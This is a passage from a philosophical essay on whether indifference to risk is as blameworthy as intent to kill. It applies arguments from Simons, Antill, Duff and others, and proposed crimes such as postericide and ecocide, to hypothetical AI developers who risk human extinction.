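How much each person values a life might explain all these judgements. Simons tries out this explanation with numbers. Suppose a morally upright person gives a weight of 10,000 to the badness of causing an innocent person's death, the life-insurance arsonist gives it 100, and the impatient arsonist gives it 10. The impatient arsonist would then be worse simply because she gives the death less weight.

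How much worse the impatient arsonist is depends heavily on whether we compare the two women by their shortfall from 10,000 or by ratio. Their shortfalls are almost equal, at 9,900 and 9,990, but one values life ten times as much as the other. We can't tell which measure to use from the idea of valuing a life.

Simons's more basic objection, which underlies his example of the torturer, is that the weight someone puts on a life is only one of the things that make an act culpable. Whether a harmless alternative was available matters most here, since that is the main difference between the impatient arsonist and the one-chance arsonist. He adds that a sliding scale suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, better than it suits people who think wrongs differ in kind.

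For the same reason, he rejects the *Model Penal Code* drafters' suggestion that purposeful, knowing and extremely reckless killers all display the same indifference. In his view, people who kill knowingly or recklessly give the victim's rights too little weight, to different degrees. People who kill on purpose instead commit themselves to bringing about the death.

### Being guided by evil

Simons refers to Thomas Nagel and Victor Tadros, who link the wrong of intending harm to how the harm then guides a person's actions. Antill does not ultimately accept Nagel's conclusion but reconstructs his argument in terms of weights. The badness of a death should count against an act with some weight R. A completely indifferent person gives it no weight, and so falls short by R. A person who wants the death counts it in favour of acting, with some weight W, and so falls short by R + W. Nagel describes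 such a person as "swimming head on against the normative current".

On this view, indifference has a limit but hatred does not, because nobody can care less than not at all, while a person can want a death to any degree. If R is 10,000, small-scale Ben is 10,000 short. If Ana mildly wants the stranger dead, with a weight of 500, she is 10,500 short, only 5% more. If killing the stranger is the main project of her life, the gap between her and Ben could be enormous. The argument supports the usual judgement that Ana is worse than Ben, but it doesn't establish by how much, and it leaves room for the view that total indifference is most of the way to being as bad as wanting the death.

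The argument also covers only people who want the death for its own sake. Antill points out that someone who kills as a means need not see anything good in the death. The life-insurance arsonist can regard it as very bad and still go ahead for the money, just as the one-chance arsonist does. Whether a death is a means or a side effect can depend on luck, since the two women might have changed places if their insurance policies had been different. Segev (2025), in *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law*, sets out an argument that culpability ultimately depends on the reasons that motivate people. If that is right, two arsonists who acted for the same money despite the same regret look equally culpable.

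Defenders of the traditional ranking can reply that intending something commits a person to making sure it happens, an argument Antill draws from Michael Bratman's work on intention and from the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe. Suppose a driver steers a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, while in another case someone saves the five by pushing a bystander in front of the tram. If the one person on the track jumps clear, the driver is relieved and, as the philosopher Philippa Foot observed, "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". If the bystander gets away, the person who pushed him has to drag him back to save the five.

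This distinguishes the two regretful arsonists. If the sleeper woke up and walked out, the one-chance arsonist would still get her house insurance and would be glad he had survived, while the life-insurance arsonist would have to find another way to kill him. Yaffe argues that her readiness to do so is already part of how she reasons, because someone who intends a death looks for ways to cause it and ignores options that would prevent it. Her reasoning is organized around his death even if she is reluctant to kill him.

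Ana and Ben differ in the same way. If the machine turned out to be harmless, Ana would look for something else that would kill the stranger, while Ben would carry on as before and never think about him.

### Two drivers

Duff defends the importance of intention by comparing two drivers who each speed towards a pedestrian, realizing that they might kill him but hoping that he will get out of the way. One does this to frighten the pedestrian by putting his life in danger, and the other is in a hurry.

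Both drivers chose to create a similar danger, so they would be equally at fault if fault were only a matter of choosing to take a risk. Duff thinks the frightening driver is attacking the pedestrian, because threatening his life is part of her purpose, while the hurried driver is not. He calls her recklessness "more active and directed" and thinks it belongs to a more serious category. If the pedestrian dies, Duff would convict her of murder, but not the hurried driver.

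Duff applies the same reasoning to a real killer, whom he calls Nielson. Nielson shot three people dead during armed robberies. He also kidnapped a young woman and kept her in a drainage shaft, bound on a narrow ledge with a wire noose round her neck. She slipped off and died. He insisted that all the deaths were accidents, and that the guns had gone off in struggles the victims had started. The court thought he was a murderer only if this was false. Duff thinks he was a murderer even if his account was true, because he had deliberately put his victims in danger of death to control them, and could not then treat their deaths as bad luck.

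The argument is convincing for Nielson, but the drivers are a less clear test. Wanting to scare a stranger is a nastier reason for speeding than being late, and Simons's frightening arsonist raises the same problem. To remove that difference, suppose that both drivers are late, and that one of them speeds up to scare a pedestrian out of her way. Duff could still say that only she is threatening the pedestrian's life. But when both drivers have the same ordinary motive, it's much harder to be sure that one of them deserves a lot more blame. The driver who scares the pedestrian has at least noticed that he is a person who might be frightened, while the other treats him as an object.

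Ben resembles the hurried driver, since the danger to the stranger does nothing to help his plans. Ana is worse than either driver because she wants the death itself. Duff's cases therefore put Ben at the less serious end of knowing risk-taking, which is a problem for anyone who thinks indifference is as bad as intent. But the hurried driver still differs from Ben because she is trying to get somewhere quickly, which might matter a good deal to her. Duff also does not tell us what she would give up to avoid hitting the pedestrian, whereas we know that Ben would not give up 12 cents for the stranger.

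### The reluctant killer

Antill bases his case against the traditional ranking on willingness to give something up. One of his examples comes from a 1989 study of women who killed, by the criminologists Angela Browne and Kirk Williams. More than half of the killings were of intimate partners, and between 75% and 93% of the women who had killed a partner reported that he had physically or psychologically abused them. Many saw his death as the only way out because they could not get a divorce or find a shelter.

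Antill's other example is Derek Chauvin, the police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck for nine minutes and 29 seconds while arresting him. The jury convicted Chauvin of manslaughter and of forms of murder that did not require an intention to kill. Antill notes that in Minnesota a premeditated killing carries a life sentence, while killing somebody by an extremely dangerous act, with a depraved mind, carries at most 25 years. Yet Chauvin could easily have arrested Floyd in other ways, while many of the women had tried everything else they could think of.

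Chauvin lacked what Antill calls "avoidance commitments". A person with these commitments looks for ways to reach her goal without hurting anyone, and takes them even if that requires some sacrifice. Antill argues that people who think intent is more blameworthy than indifference have considered only one way circumstances might change. They imagine the victim moving out of reach, and notice that the person who intends to kill would go after him. They overlook the possibility of a harmless but less convenient way to reach the same goal.

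| What changes | The reluctant killer, who needs the death | The callous person, who doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim moves out of the way | Goes after him | Carries on, and the victim lives |
| A longer, harmless route to the same goal opens up | Takes the longer route, and the victim lives | Keeps to the short route, and the victim dies |

The reluctant killer's readiness to pursue an escaping victim may never affect anything, because her first attempt may succeed. The callous person, by contrast, has often actually failed to take a longer route. Chauvin had other ways to make the arrest, the impatient arsonist had the hour, and Ben had the 12 cents. It seems reasonable to blame people more for alternatives they passed up than for what they would have done if events had gone differently, which further supports Antill.

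But the women in the study had a powerful reason to want to escape, and this may explain much of our sympathy for them. Antill therefore tries the argument on people who kill for money:

- A desperate man kills somebody for $10,000 of life insurance after failing to find any lawful way to get the money. He would gladly have taken an unpleasant job instead.
- A professional assassin has plenty of other ways to earn $10,000, but enjoys the challenge and the flexible hours.
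- An impatient arsonist wants $10,000 of insurance money and knows there is a chance that somebody is in the house. He doesn't bother to check that it is empty.
- A reluctant arsonist suspects that somebody is inside but will have no other opportunity. He would have taken a safer one if he could.

The usual ranking groups the desperate man with the assassin because both kill on purpose, and groups the two arsonists because both are reckless. Antill thinks the two reluctant people have more in common with each other than either has with his callous counterpart. He considers the desperate man much less culpable than the impatient arsonist.

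This last judgement depends on the odds. On Antill's arithmetic, the desperate man valued the life at no more than $10,000. If being careful would have cost the impatient arsonist $50, and he thought there was a 5% chance of killing somebody, he valued the life at no more than $1,000. If he thought the chance was one in 200, his upper limit would also be $10,000 ($50 ÷ 0.005), and at longer odds it would be higher than the desperate man's. So the argument doesn't show that every careless risk is worse than a reluctant killing. It is strongest when the risk is high and avoiding it costs little.

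Sarch claims that intending a harm adds to a person's culpability, but does not claim that everyone who intends a harm is worse than everyone who merely foresees one. Antill's pairs do not clearly contradict this version of the double effect doctrine, because they vary people's reasons and alternatives as well as their intentions. Antill replies that criminal codes do not hold those things constant either. A code treats the desperate man as more culpable than the impatient arsonist whatever their motives, so anyone defending the code has to defend that ranking too.

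The reply works well against criminal codes, but it matters less for moral blame, because there we can consider a person's motives, alternatives and intentions together. Antill accepts that purpose makes some difference. He grants that the reluctant killer may be more culpable than the reluctant risk-taker, and he says Chauvin would have been worse if he had been trying to kill Floyd. So his disagreement with Sarch about blame is mainly about how much purpose counts when we compare someone who has it with someone who ignored an easy alternative.

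Avoidance commitments do not help Ana's case. They concern whether a person would choose another way to reach her goal, and if the goal is the stranger's death, every way of reaching it kills him. For a reluctant killer, the death is a means. If Ana had needed the stranger's death for some further purpose, and would have welcomed a way to achieve that purpose without killing him, she would be much closer to the desperate man.

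Antill also applies his account to people who never notice the danger. If Chauvin had truly been unaware that Floyd might die, Antill thinks it would have been because Floyd's life mattered so little to him that he didn't stop to consider it. Antill thinks Chauvin would not have looked for a safer way to make the arrest, and would have gone ahead even if he had known. He therefore thinks the difference between recklessness and negligence should be irrelevant when both come from the same callousness. He mentions a scene in the film *Casablanca* in which a man supposes that Rick despises him, and Rick's answer, that he probably would if he ever thought about him, leaves the man worse off than contempt would have.

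Eli is in that position towards the stranger, since he never asks whether the machine could hurt anyone. If Antill is right, Eli's ignorance makes him no less blameworthy than Ben, except perhaps by the small amount that Greenberg's argument allows. Eli and Ben are much closer to each other in blameworthiness than either is to someone who would have paid.

### How ordinary people judge

The philosophers' examples rely on readers sharing their reactions, so it helps to know what other people think. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman whose subordinate proposes a profitable new programme that will also harm the environment. The chairman approves it, saying he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story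 about a programme that would help the environment, and the chairman was just as indifferent to that effect. Most of them said he did not help it intentionally.

The chairman was not trying to harm the environment, so these people used the word "intentionally" for a side effect that he foresaw and didn't care about. In everyday speech, it seems, indifference to a harm can be enough to make someone responsible for it in the way we usually reserve for intended harms. That gives some support to the view that the gap between Ben and Ana is narrower than lawyers suppose.

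The chairman experiment is weak support. The side effect was good in one story and bad in the other, but the chairman's attitude to it was the same in both, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged him less harshly if he had been sorry about the harm. The chairman was also told that the harm would happen, while Ben thinks the stranger will probably survive. And people can call a harm intentional without thinking that someone who causes it deserves as much blame as someone who wants it.

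The experiment by Shen and his co-authors on the *Model Penal Code*'s categories partly supports the opposite view. Their subjects could reliably tell purpose from knowledge, so most people do seem to notice whether somebody was trying to cause the harm, however the arsonist example is explained.

The subjects had trouble distinguishing knowledge from recklessness, and the researchers suggested that they may not have understood the difference. In an earlier note, Antill proposed that people may understand it but reject the idea that a higher estimate of the risk always makes somebody more culpable. If so, their difficulty would be a sensible reaction to categories that leave out how much the person cared. An experiment that kept the risk constant, and varied whether the person regretted it or could easily have avoided it, would help decide between these explanations. Simons wrote in 2014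 that he was working with several of the researchers on broadly similar studies, including how people react to culpable indifference.

Until there is clear evidence of that sort, the experiments can't settle whether Ben or Ana is worse. They do suggest that the way people talk about blame fits neither the view that only intention matters nor the view that intention makes no difference.

### Where indifference wins, loses and ties

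The results of these comparisons depend on what is held constant. Some of the judgements below are Simons's or Antill's, and the ones about Ben and Ana apply the two writers' reasoning to the small version of the builders' choice.

| The indifferent person | The person who acts on purpose | Who is more to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The impatient arsonist, who won't wait an hour | The life-insurance arsonist, who has no other way to get the money | The impatient arsonist |
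| A callous risk-taker at high odds, with a cheap way to avoid the harm | A reluctant killer who has tried everything else | The risk-taker, though less clearly as the odds fall |
| The driver who speeds because she is late | A driver who is also late and speeds to scare the pedestrian off the road | Close to a tie |
| The pilot who bombs early to watch the football | The pilot who kills civilians to terrorize the enemy | Close to a tie, or the terror bomber |
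| The driver who speeds because she is late | The driver who speeds to frighten the pedestrian for its own sake | The frightening driver |
| Ben, who won't spend 12 cents on the stranger's safety | Ana, who wants the stranger dead | Ana |

The argument that indifference is as blameworthy as intent is strongest when the comparison is with people who kill as a means and would have preferred not to. People who want the harm for its own sake are more blameworthy than the indifferent, because they give the victim's life negative weight and will keep trying if the first attempt fails. The case of the two arsonists doesn't change this, since the life-insurance arsonist wanted the sleeper dead only for the money.

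Ana is therefore more to blame than Ben when only one stranger is at risk and she and Ben are otherwise alike. It is harder to say how much more. Both leave the stranger with a 5% chance of dying, and both could reduce it for almost nothing. If the stranger asked Ben to spend the 12 cents, Ben would say that it wasn't worth the trouble, and the stranger could resent that answer nearly as much as being hated. The difference between Ana and Ben would be much larger if the precaution had cost Ben his house, because his refusal would then show very little about him.

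The result also depends on why Ana wants the death. If the person at risk were a husband who beat her, and she had sought help from the police, her family and a shelter before turning to the machine, she would still intend to kill him. But most people would think better of her than of a man who let a stranger run the same risk to save 12 cents.

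## When the risk falls on everyone

Ana is more to blame than Ben when their machine endangers one stranger. The system they work on endangers 8.3 billion people, and whether those stakes change the ranking depends on whom we compare Ben with. Ana puts the same people in the same danger, so the size of the stakes can't by itself make either of them worse than the other. Someone who sets out to murder one person endangers far fewer people than Ben does, so the size of the stakes may matter a great deal in that comparison. Calling Ben as bad as a murderer therefore requires a different argument from calling him as bad as someone trying to end humanity.

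### 415 million expected deaths

Suppose a man who hates his business partner poisons him, certain that the poison will work, and it does. Ben's system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so its expected death toll is 415 million (5% of 8.3 billion), compared with one for the poisoner.

The figure of 415 million is an average over a 19 in 20 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 20 chance that everybody does. It also covers the whole project, and Ben's refusal to pay for the precaution accounts for only 83 million of those expected deaths. Cho pays for the precaution but still goes ahead with a system that carries 332 million expected deaths (4% of 8.3 billion). If blame depended only on expected deaths, Cho would be four-fifths as blameworthy as Ben and 332 million times as blameworthy as the poisoner. That is hard to accept, because she spent $1 billion to make people safer.

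So Ben's blame must depend on both how big the danger was and how little weight he gave it. He has treated each person on Earth as he treated the stranger, but now 8.3 billion people can make the same complaint.

### Blame that grows with the stakes

Ignoring a danger to many people seems worse than ignoring the same danger to one. Suppose two factory owners each know of a 5% chance that a leak will kill everyone nearby. Each could cut the chance to 4% for 12 cents per person at risk, but neither does. One factory is next to a cottage where one man lives, and the other is next to a city of a million people. The owners care equally little about each neighbour, but the owner near the city seems much worse, even though her precaution would have cost $120,000 rather than 12 cents.

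If blame grows in this way, Ben is worse than the poisoner. The poisoner's attitude to his victim is worse than Ben's attitude to any one person, because the poisoner wanted his victim dead. But as the number of people Ben ignores goes up, his disregard for all of them must at some point outweigh the poisoner's hatred of one, and 8.3 billion people are very likely enough.

Blame can't grow in proportion to expected deaths, though. We would have no idea how to blame somebody hundreds of millions of times as much as a murderer. Strict proportion also gives odd results when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a builder won't spend $10,000 on a precaution that would cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The precaution would have prevented 8.3 expected deaths, yet few people would call him worse than the poisoner. They would probably doubt that anybody could measure such a small change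 in the risk.

In *Endangering humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue that helps with such cases. Under this test, we can stop arguing about exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant, and preventing it would not be too burdensome given what we could lose. The likelihood is significant if we understand well how the loss would come about and the conditions for it are building up.

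The one-in-a-billion precaution fails this test. Ben's precaution does much better, since 5% is far from negligible and 12 cents per person is not an excessive cost. A real AI developer could say that nobody understands how the disaster would happen, since McKinnon lists AI among the dangers for which we have far less evidence and theory than for climate change. That reply wouldn't help Ben much, because he knows the risk is 5%.

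### A ceiling on blame

If each additional life at stake adds less blame than the one before, blame may eventually stop growing. No one can spend more than a lifetime in prison, and there is presumably a limit to how much one person can resent another. If Ana and Ben have both reached the limit of blame, they are equally to blame. This is the shortest argument that indifference to humanity's survival is as blameworthy as intending its end.

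One problem with this argument is that people can deserve more punishment than we can give them. If one murderer killed three people and another killed thirty, both may get life sentences, but we don't conclude that they are equally to blame.

Cho's case is a harder problem for the ceiling. She also exposes everyone to a 4% chance of death, so if high stakes alone put a person at the ceiling, she would be there with Ana and Ben. A defender of the ceiling will want to reply that her concern for people keeps her below it. If so, a person's attitude still affects her blame when everyone's life is at stake, and it would be strange if Cho's concern counted but Ana's wish for everybody to die did not.

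The defender could say instead that attitudes count only up to a point, and that total disregard for 8.3 billion people is already as bad as a person can be. Suppose Ana loses her wish for replacement overnight, keeps her job for the salary, and gives the danger no more weight than Ben does. She has not become a good person, but she seems less to blame for what she does the next day than for what she did the day before. If so, some attitudes are worse than total disregard.

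### What intent adds at this scale

Duff distinguishes the driver who attacks a pedestrian from the one who only endangers him, and McKinnon applies this distinction to dangers that threaten all of humanity. We judge the attacker by the reasons she acted on and the reckless person by the reasons he should have paid attention to. On this account, Ana attacks everyone and Ben endangers everyone, and adding more victims does not turn one kind of act into the other.

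The scale may still affect how much worse Ana is than Ben. On the argument about being guided by evil, she was 5% worse when one stranger was at risk, because her wish for the death added 500 to the 10,000 by which they each fell short. If she separately wishes for the death of each of the 8.3 billion people, she is still 5% worse.

But Ana may have nothing against anybody in particular. She may want a single outcome, a world that belongs to AI systems, and that wish need not get stronger as the population grows. Even if it counted for a million, it would add only about one part in 83 million to the 83 trillion that she and Ben should both have given to people's lives (8.3 billion lives × 10,000). Simons gave good reasons to doubt that any single number can measure blame, so this arithmetic doesn't show that Ana and Ben are nearly equally blameworthy. It does suggest that how their blame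 compares depends on whether Ana hates people or only wants what their deaths would bring.

Persistence also distinguishes Ana from Ben less clearly than it did when one stranger was at risk. If the system were harmless, Ana would build another. Ben would probably build another too, for ordinary reasons, and he would accept the same odds again because he gives the danger no weight. After 14 such systems, the chance of at least one disaster would be 51%. An indifferent builder can therefore be nearly as dangerous as a hostile one as long as building dangerous systems is profitable. Ben is still less to blame, because he would switch to a safe design if one were cheaper, and Ana would not.

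Someone who thinks that attacking people is a different kind of wrong from endangering them might also blame the poisoner more than Ben. On that view, no amount of endangering people is as bad as a murder. But anyone who holds it must also say that the factory owner beside the city is less to blame than the poisoner, although she ignored a 5% chance of a million deaths to save $120,000. Some people will accept that, but it goes further than the *Model Penal Code*, which puts the worst reckless killers in the same category as purposeful ones. It is more plausible that intent makes Ana worse than Ben but does not make everyone who intends a death worse than Ben.

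### What Ben disregards

Most clearly, Ben gives no weight to the lives of people alive now. He also ignores their consent, since nobody asked them whether they would accept a 5% chance of death so that the work could continue. He may be ignoring the continuation of humanity as well.

Philosophers disagree about whether the end of humanity would be bad apart from the deaths it involved. Some think it would, because happy people who would otherwise have been born never would be. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) rejected this reason as a contractualist. Contractualists think an act is wrong when we can't justify it to each person it affects, and someone who is never born isn't there to ask for a justification. She also rejected the loss of civilization as a reason. The reasons she accepted were the suffering and death of existing people and the psychological trauma that extinction might cause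 them. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to the way she treats people who might never exist, and make the same objection to Johann Frick.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) gives a different reason to care about continuation. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind people's capacities for language, moral thought, art and science. Cherishing something is different from wanting as much of it as possible, so Frick can say that we should keep humanity going without saying that we should fill the world with people.

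Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds it unclear what this valuable thing is. People die, so humanity survives only if new people replace them. She also imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but she thinks many people would say that humanity had not. If humanity is a set of capabilities, it might continue without any humans, and a builder could use this to argue that AI successors would be just as valuable as people.

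McKinnon describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. Your life would be no shorter, but Scheffler thinks you would lose much of your reason to carry on with your projects. This is obvious for cancer research, but he thinks the knowledge would also affect everyday activities and pleasures. If he is right, someone who gives no weight to humanity's future is also ignoring something that matters a great deal to living people, whether or not those people have thought about it.

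This disagreement makes little difference in Ben's case, because a 5% chance of killing everyone alive is enough to condemn him on all these views, including the contractualist one. The disagreement would matter more if replacement killed nobody.

Suppose that if the system went wrong, it would leave every living person healthy but unable to have children. People would grow old, and after about a century only AI systems would remain. The system would be expected to cause no deaths. But if Ben refused to pay $1 billion to cut the risk from 5% to 4%, he would still be ignoring whether people consent, because many want children and none agreed to this risk. Scheffler would add that he was threatening the point of much of what people do. Frick would say that he was also ignoring the value of humanity itself.

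McKinnon discusses a case that shows how much consent matters. In it, most people come to agree with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, and choose to stop having children. Within 100 years humanity is close to extinction. McKinnon doubts that these people violate anybody's rights, since that would imply a duty to have children. If only the continuation of humanity mattered, their choice would be as bad as the infertility that Ben risks. But most people would see a large difference between choosing not to have children and losing the ability because a builder wanted to save money.

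Ben would be less to blame for risking everyone's infertility than for risking everyone's death. But he would still be endangering something central to billions of lives for 12 cents each, so his disregard would not be a minor fault even if no one died.

### Numbers nobody can picture

Nobody can picture 415 million deaths, so Ben might say that his failure to react to them is a human limit and not a fault. The German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards, thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. We can mourn one person, and perhaps several, but our feelings don't grow to match a million. Anders did not think this excused anybody. He thought people had a duty to stretch their imagination until it caught up with what they could make.

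In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported experiments on how ordinary people think about human extinction. The 2,507 participants were drawn from the British public, the American public and students in Britain. The researchers adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%, because extinction would also prevent everything that future people might experience and achieve.

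Schubert and his co-authors used a catastrophe that kills 80% of people in place of Parfit's 99%. They asked participants to rank the three outcomes, and then to say whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference in badness. Only about 23% chose the step to extinction. Other groups answered changed versions of the question:

| Version of the question | Share who thought the step to extinction was the greater difference |
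|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | About 23% |
| It kills zebras instead of people | About 44% |
| It makes people infertile but does not otherwise harm them | About 47% |
| Participants are reminded to think about the long-term consequences | About 50% |
| Participants learn that humanity would otherwise have a far better future | About 77% |

The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering and don't think much about the lost future unless something draws their attention to it. Most participants still thought that extinction should be prevented.

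This helps Ben a little, because if decent people often overlook the loss of humanity's future, his overlooking it is weak evidence that he doesn't care about others. It does not help him with the deaths, which the participants readily noticed. The experiments also measured how bad people thought the outcomes were, not how much they would blame someone for risking them.

Anders's limit does not help Ben much either. Ben is not to blame if he can't feel the difference between a million deaths and 8.3 billion. But practical indifference depends on how much weight he gives the danger when he acts, and he can give it weight without picturing the deaths. He can't picture $1 billion any better than a billion people, yet the amount still affected his decision. He can also understand the death of one person without unusual imagination, and he would not spend 12 cents to guard against it.

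The same limit affects anyone who tries to judge him. It is easy to imagine a poisoning and to hate the man who did it, but Ben's refusal is a line in a budget. If we are angrier at the poisoner, that may be because we can picture his victim, not because he is more to blame. So our anger is poor evidence against the view that Ben is worse, though that doesn't show the view is right.

### Postericide, omnicide and ecocide

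Lawyers and philosophers have proposed new international crimes of endangering humanity or the natural world, and have had to decide whether indifference is enough for guilt.

McKinnon proposes a crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is near extinction when a process is under way that could quickly wipe out the population if it continued. A small population is not necessarily near extinction. For example, the whole species may once have consisted of 2,000 to 5,000 early humans, and McKinnon imagines a future in which a benign AI keeps a few people safe and helps them reproduce.

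She bases the crime on human security, meaning people's reliable access to the basic goods they need. A process that threatened to kill everyone would destroy that security for people alive now and for those born later. She finds the arguments for the value of humanity's continuation interesting, and thinks some may be true, but she doesn't base the crime on that value because she thinks international criminal law is unlikely to be broad enough to protect it.

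People can lose their security before anyone dies, so McKinnon models postericide on drunk driving, which is a crime even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone. This model suits extinction particularly well because nobody would be left to prosecute the crime afterwards.

The philosopher Larry May thinks that a crime against humanity must usually target people as members of a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Someone who endangers everyone does not single out any group, so May's theory has the odd result of excluding postericide from international crimes because it threatens too many people. McKinnon rejects that part of the theory. She prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough. She also uses Duff's idea that criminals must answer to a community, which here is the whole of humanity.

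McKinnon's account of recklessness may not fully fit Ben. She describes reckless people as aware that the danger they create is impermissible and of the reasons against it. Ben knows how large the danger is, but he may never have asked whether he was allowed to impose it. The standard legal definition does not excuse him on that ground, because it requires him to be aware of the risk but leaves others to decide whether the risk was justified.

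One of McKinnon's examples raises a similar difficulty. She imagines a president who thinks climate change is a hoax, ignores the scientific evidence and wrecks the agreement that might have prevented catastrophe. If he sincerely believes it is a hoax, he is not conscious of the danger and is closer to Dev or Eli than to Ben. McKinnon does not claim that the example settles who is at fault, and she leaves the mental element of the crime for later work.

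A separate proposal would create a crime of omnicide, limited to the intentional destruction of humanity. The argument for it is that omnicide differs from genocide and crimes against humanity, and that new technologies could soon allow many governments, groups and individuals to end humanity on their own. The clearest case would be someone who released an engineered virus to kill everyone. The crime would also cover Ana if it included attempts, but it would not cover Ben, because he does not intend to destroy humanity.

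Genocide requires a specific intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, as Killean notes in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* An official who lets a million people die because he doesn't care about them is therefore not guilty of genocide, while one who kills far fewer in order to destroy their ethnic group is. This suggests that lawyers think purpose matters even when the number of victims is very large. Genocide is an imperfect guide to Ana's case, though, because part of what is terrible about it is that the killers single people out.

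The best-known definition of ecocide, or severe environmental destruction, was deliberately written not to require intent. Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021), written by twelve lawyers, proposes adding ecocide to the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. It defines ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts "committed with knowledge that there is a substantial likelihood" of severe damage to the environment that is also widespread or long-term. An act is wanton if the person committing it recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

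The Rome Statute's usual rule is stricter. Most courts and commentators think it requires a person either to mean to cause a result or to be nearly certain of it. The panel thought this would miss people who knew that terrible damage was likely and carried on anyway, so it chose recklessness or *dolus eventualis*. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a person need not specifically intend to harm the environment under this definition. In *200 Words to Save the Planet*, Kate Mackintosh, the panel's deputy co-chair, gives a further reason for punishing the danger rather than the damage. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the damage would not have happened without the accused, which is especially hard with climate change.

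McKinnon and the Stop Ecocide Foundation panel disagree about how new such a crime would be. McKinnon wrote in 2017 that international criminal law had no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The panel pointed to the war crime of launching an attack knowing it will do excessive damage, and to genocide, which does not require the group to be destroyed. It also relied on decisions of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that accepted reckless disregard as enough for wanton destruction. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, challenges using such decisions to show that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general.

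| Proposed crime | Fault required | Ana | Ben | Cho | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicide | Intention | Yes, if attempts count | No | No | No |
| Postericide | Intention or recklessness | Yes | Probably, if he knew that the danger was impermissible | Possibly, because she goes ahead at 4% | No |
| Ecocide | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood, and an unlawful or wanton act | Doubtful at 5% | Doubtful at 5% | Doubtful at 4% | No |

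The proposed definition of ecocide might not cover even Ana, who is trying to kill everyone. It requires a "substantial likelihood" of damage, which sounds higher than the "substantial risk" in the *Model Penal Code*, and the panel wrote that it wanted to catch conduct with a "high likelihood" of severe damage. A 5% chance may not be enough, and the definition makes no exception for people who want the damage. It is also unclear whether a disaster that killed people but left the rest of nature unharmed would count as damage to the environment. The panel did include grave effects on human life in its definition of severe damage, but Killean sees it as a merit of the proposal that it recognizes environmental harm in its own right.

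A law that covers both intention and recklessness would not make Ana and Ben equally blameworthy, just as a murder statute that covers both does not make reckless killers as blameworthy as intentional ones. McKinnon's proposal and the ecocide definition both rest on the judgement that knowingly ignoring a vast possible harm can be bad enough to count as an international crime.

None of the three applies to Eli, because he never learned about the danger. McKinnon worries that a law of postericide might lead rich and powerful people to hide what they are doing, which could make extinction more likely.

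## Replies open to an accused builder

If Ben is accused of indifference, he might deny that there was a danger, that he could do anything about it, or that it was wrong to expose people to it. A builder could give any of these answers honestly. But an answer reduces Ben's blame only if it describes something he believed when he refused the precaution. An excuse he thought of after the accusation has no more bearing on that decision than later remorse does.

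### "I do not believe there is a risk"

Dev could say this sincerely, because he thinks his system can't kill everyone. Ben could truthfully say something that sounds similar. He thinks there is a 95% chance that nothing will go wrong, so he does not believe a disaster will happen.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, compares women who each spoon cyanide into a man's coffee. Anne thinks the cyanide is sugar, and if she is not to blame for thinking so, she is not to blame for the poisoning. Alice thinks it is as likely to be cyanide as sugar. She doesn't know she is poisoning anybody either, but that doesn't excuse her, because she knows she might be. Harman concludes that a false belief may excuse people, but mere ignorance does not. A builder who points out that nobody has proved his system dangerous is only claiming ignorance, which puts him in Alice's position.

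Eli has no false belief either, since he never reached a view. English courts could treat him more harshly than Dev under the *Caldwell* rule, which the House of Lords abandoned in 2003. That rule did not cover someone who, like Dev, thought about an obvious risk and decided, however unreasonably, that there was none. In cases like *Morgan*, Duff would also require the belief to be reasonable.

Harman is replying to Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), which bears on how much checking makes a belief reasonable. Rosen thinks we should blame people for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant. According to Harman, this view holds that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they failed to take the precautions of a person of ordinary prudence, such as asking questions or stopping to think. One of Rosen's examples is a surgeon who orders type A blood for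 a type B patient because she forgot to double-check the chart. Rosen thinks she should have asked somebody to remind her if she is often forgetful, but is not to blame if nobody could have foreseen the lapse.

Dev can't expect to notice every danger himself, so it matters whether he arranged for others to tell him about the ones he missed. A prudent surgeon takes more care over a patient's blood type than over a bandage, and with 8.3 billion lives at stake, Dev needs to have taken far more care than he would before releasing a new phone.

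Dev might do all this and still believe what suits him. The philosopher Michelle Moody-Adams argues that people who benefit from an accepted practice may avoid learning that it is wrong, without realizing it. A whole privileged group can do this, so Dev should not be too reassured by his colleagues' agreement, since their salaries depend on the same belief. Harman is inclined to think that someone can be to blame for a belief he holds because he wants it to be true, even if he checked it properly. Rosen would object that a belief is something that happens to a person, not something he does.

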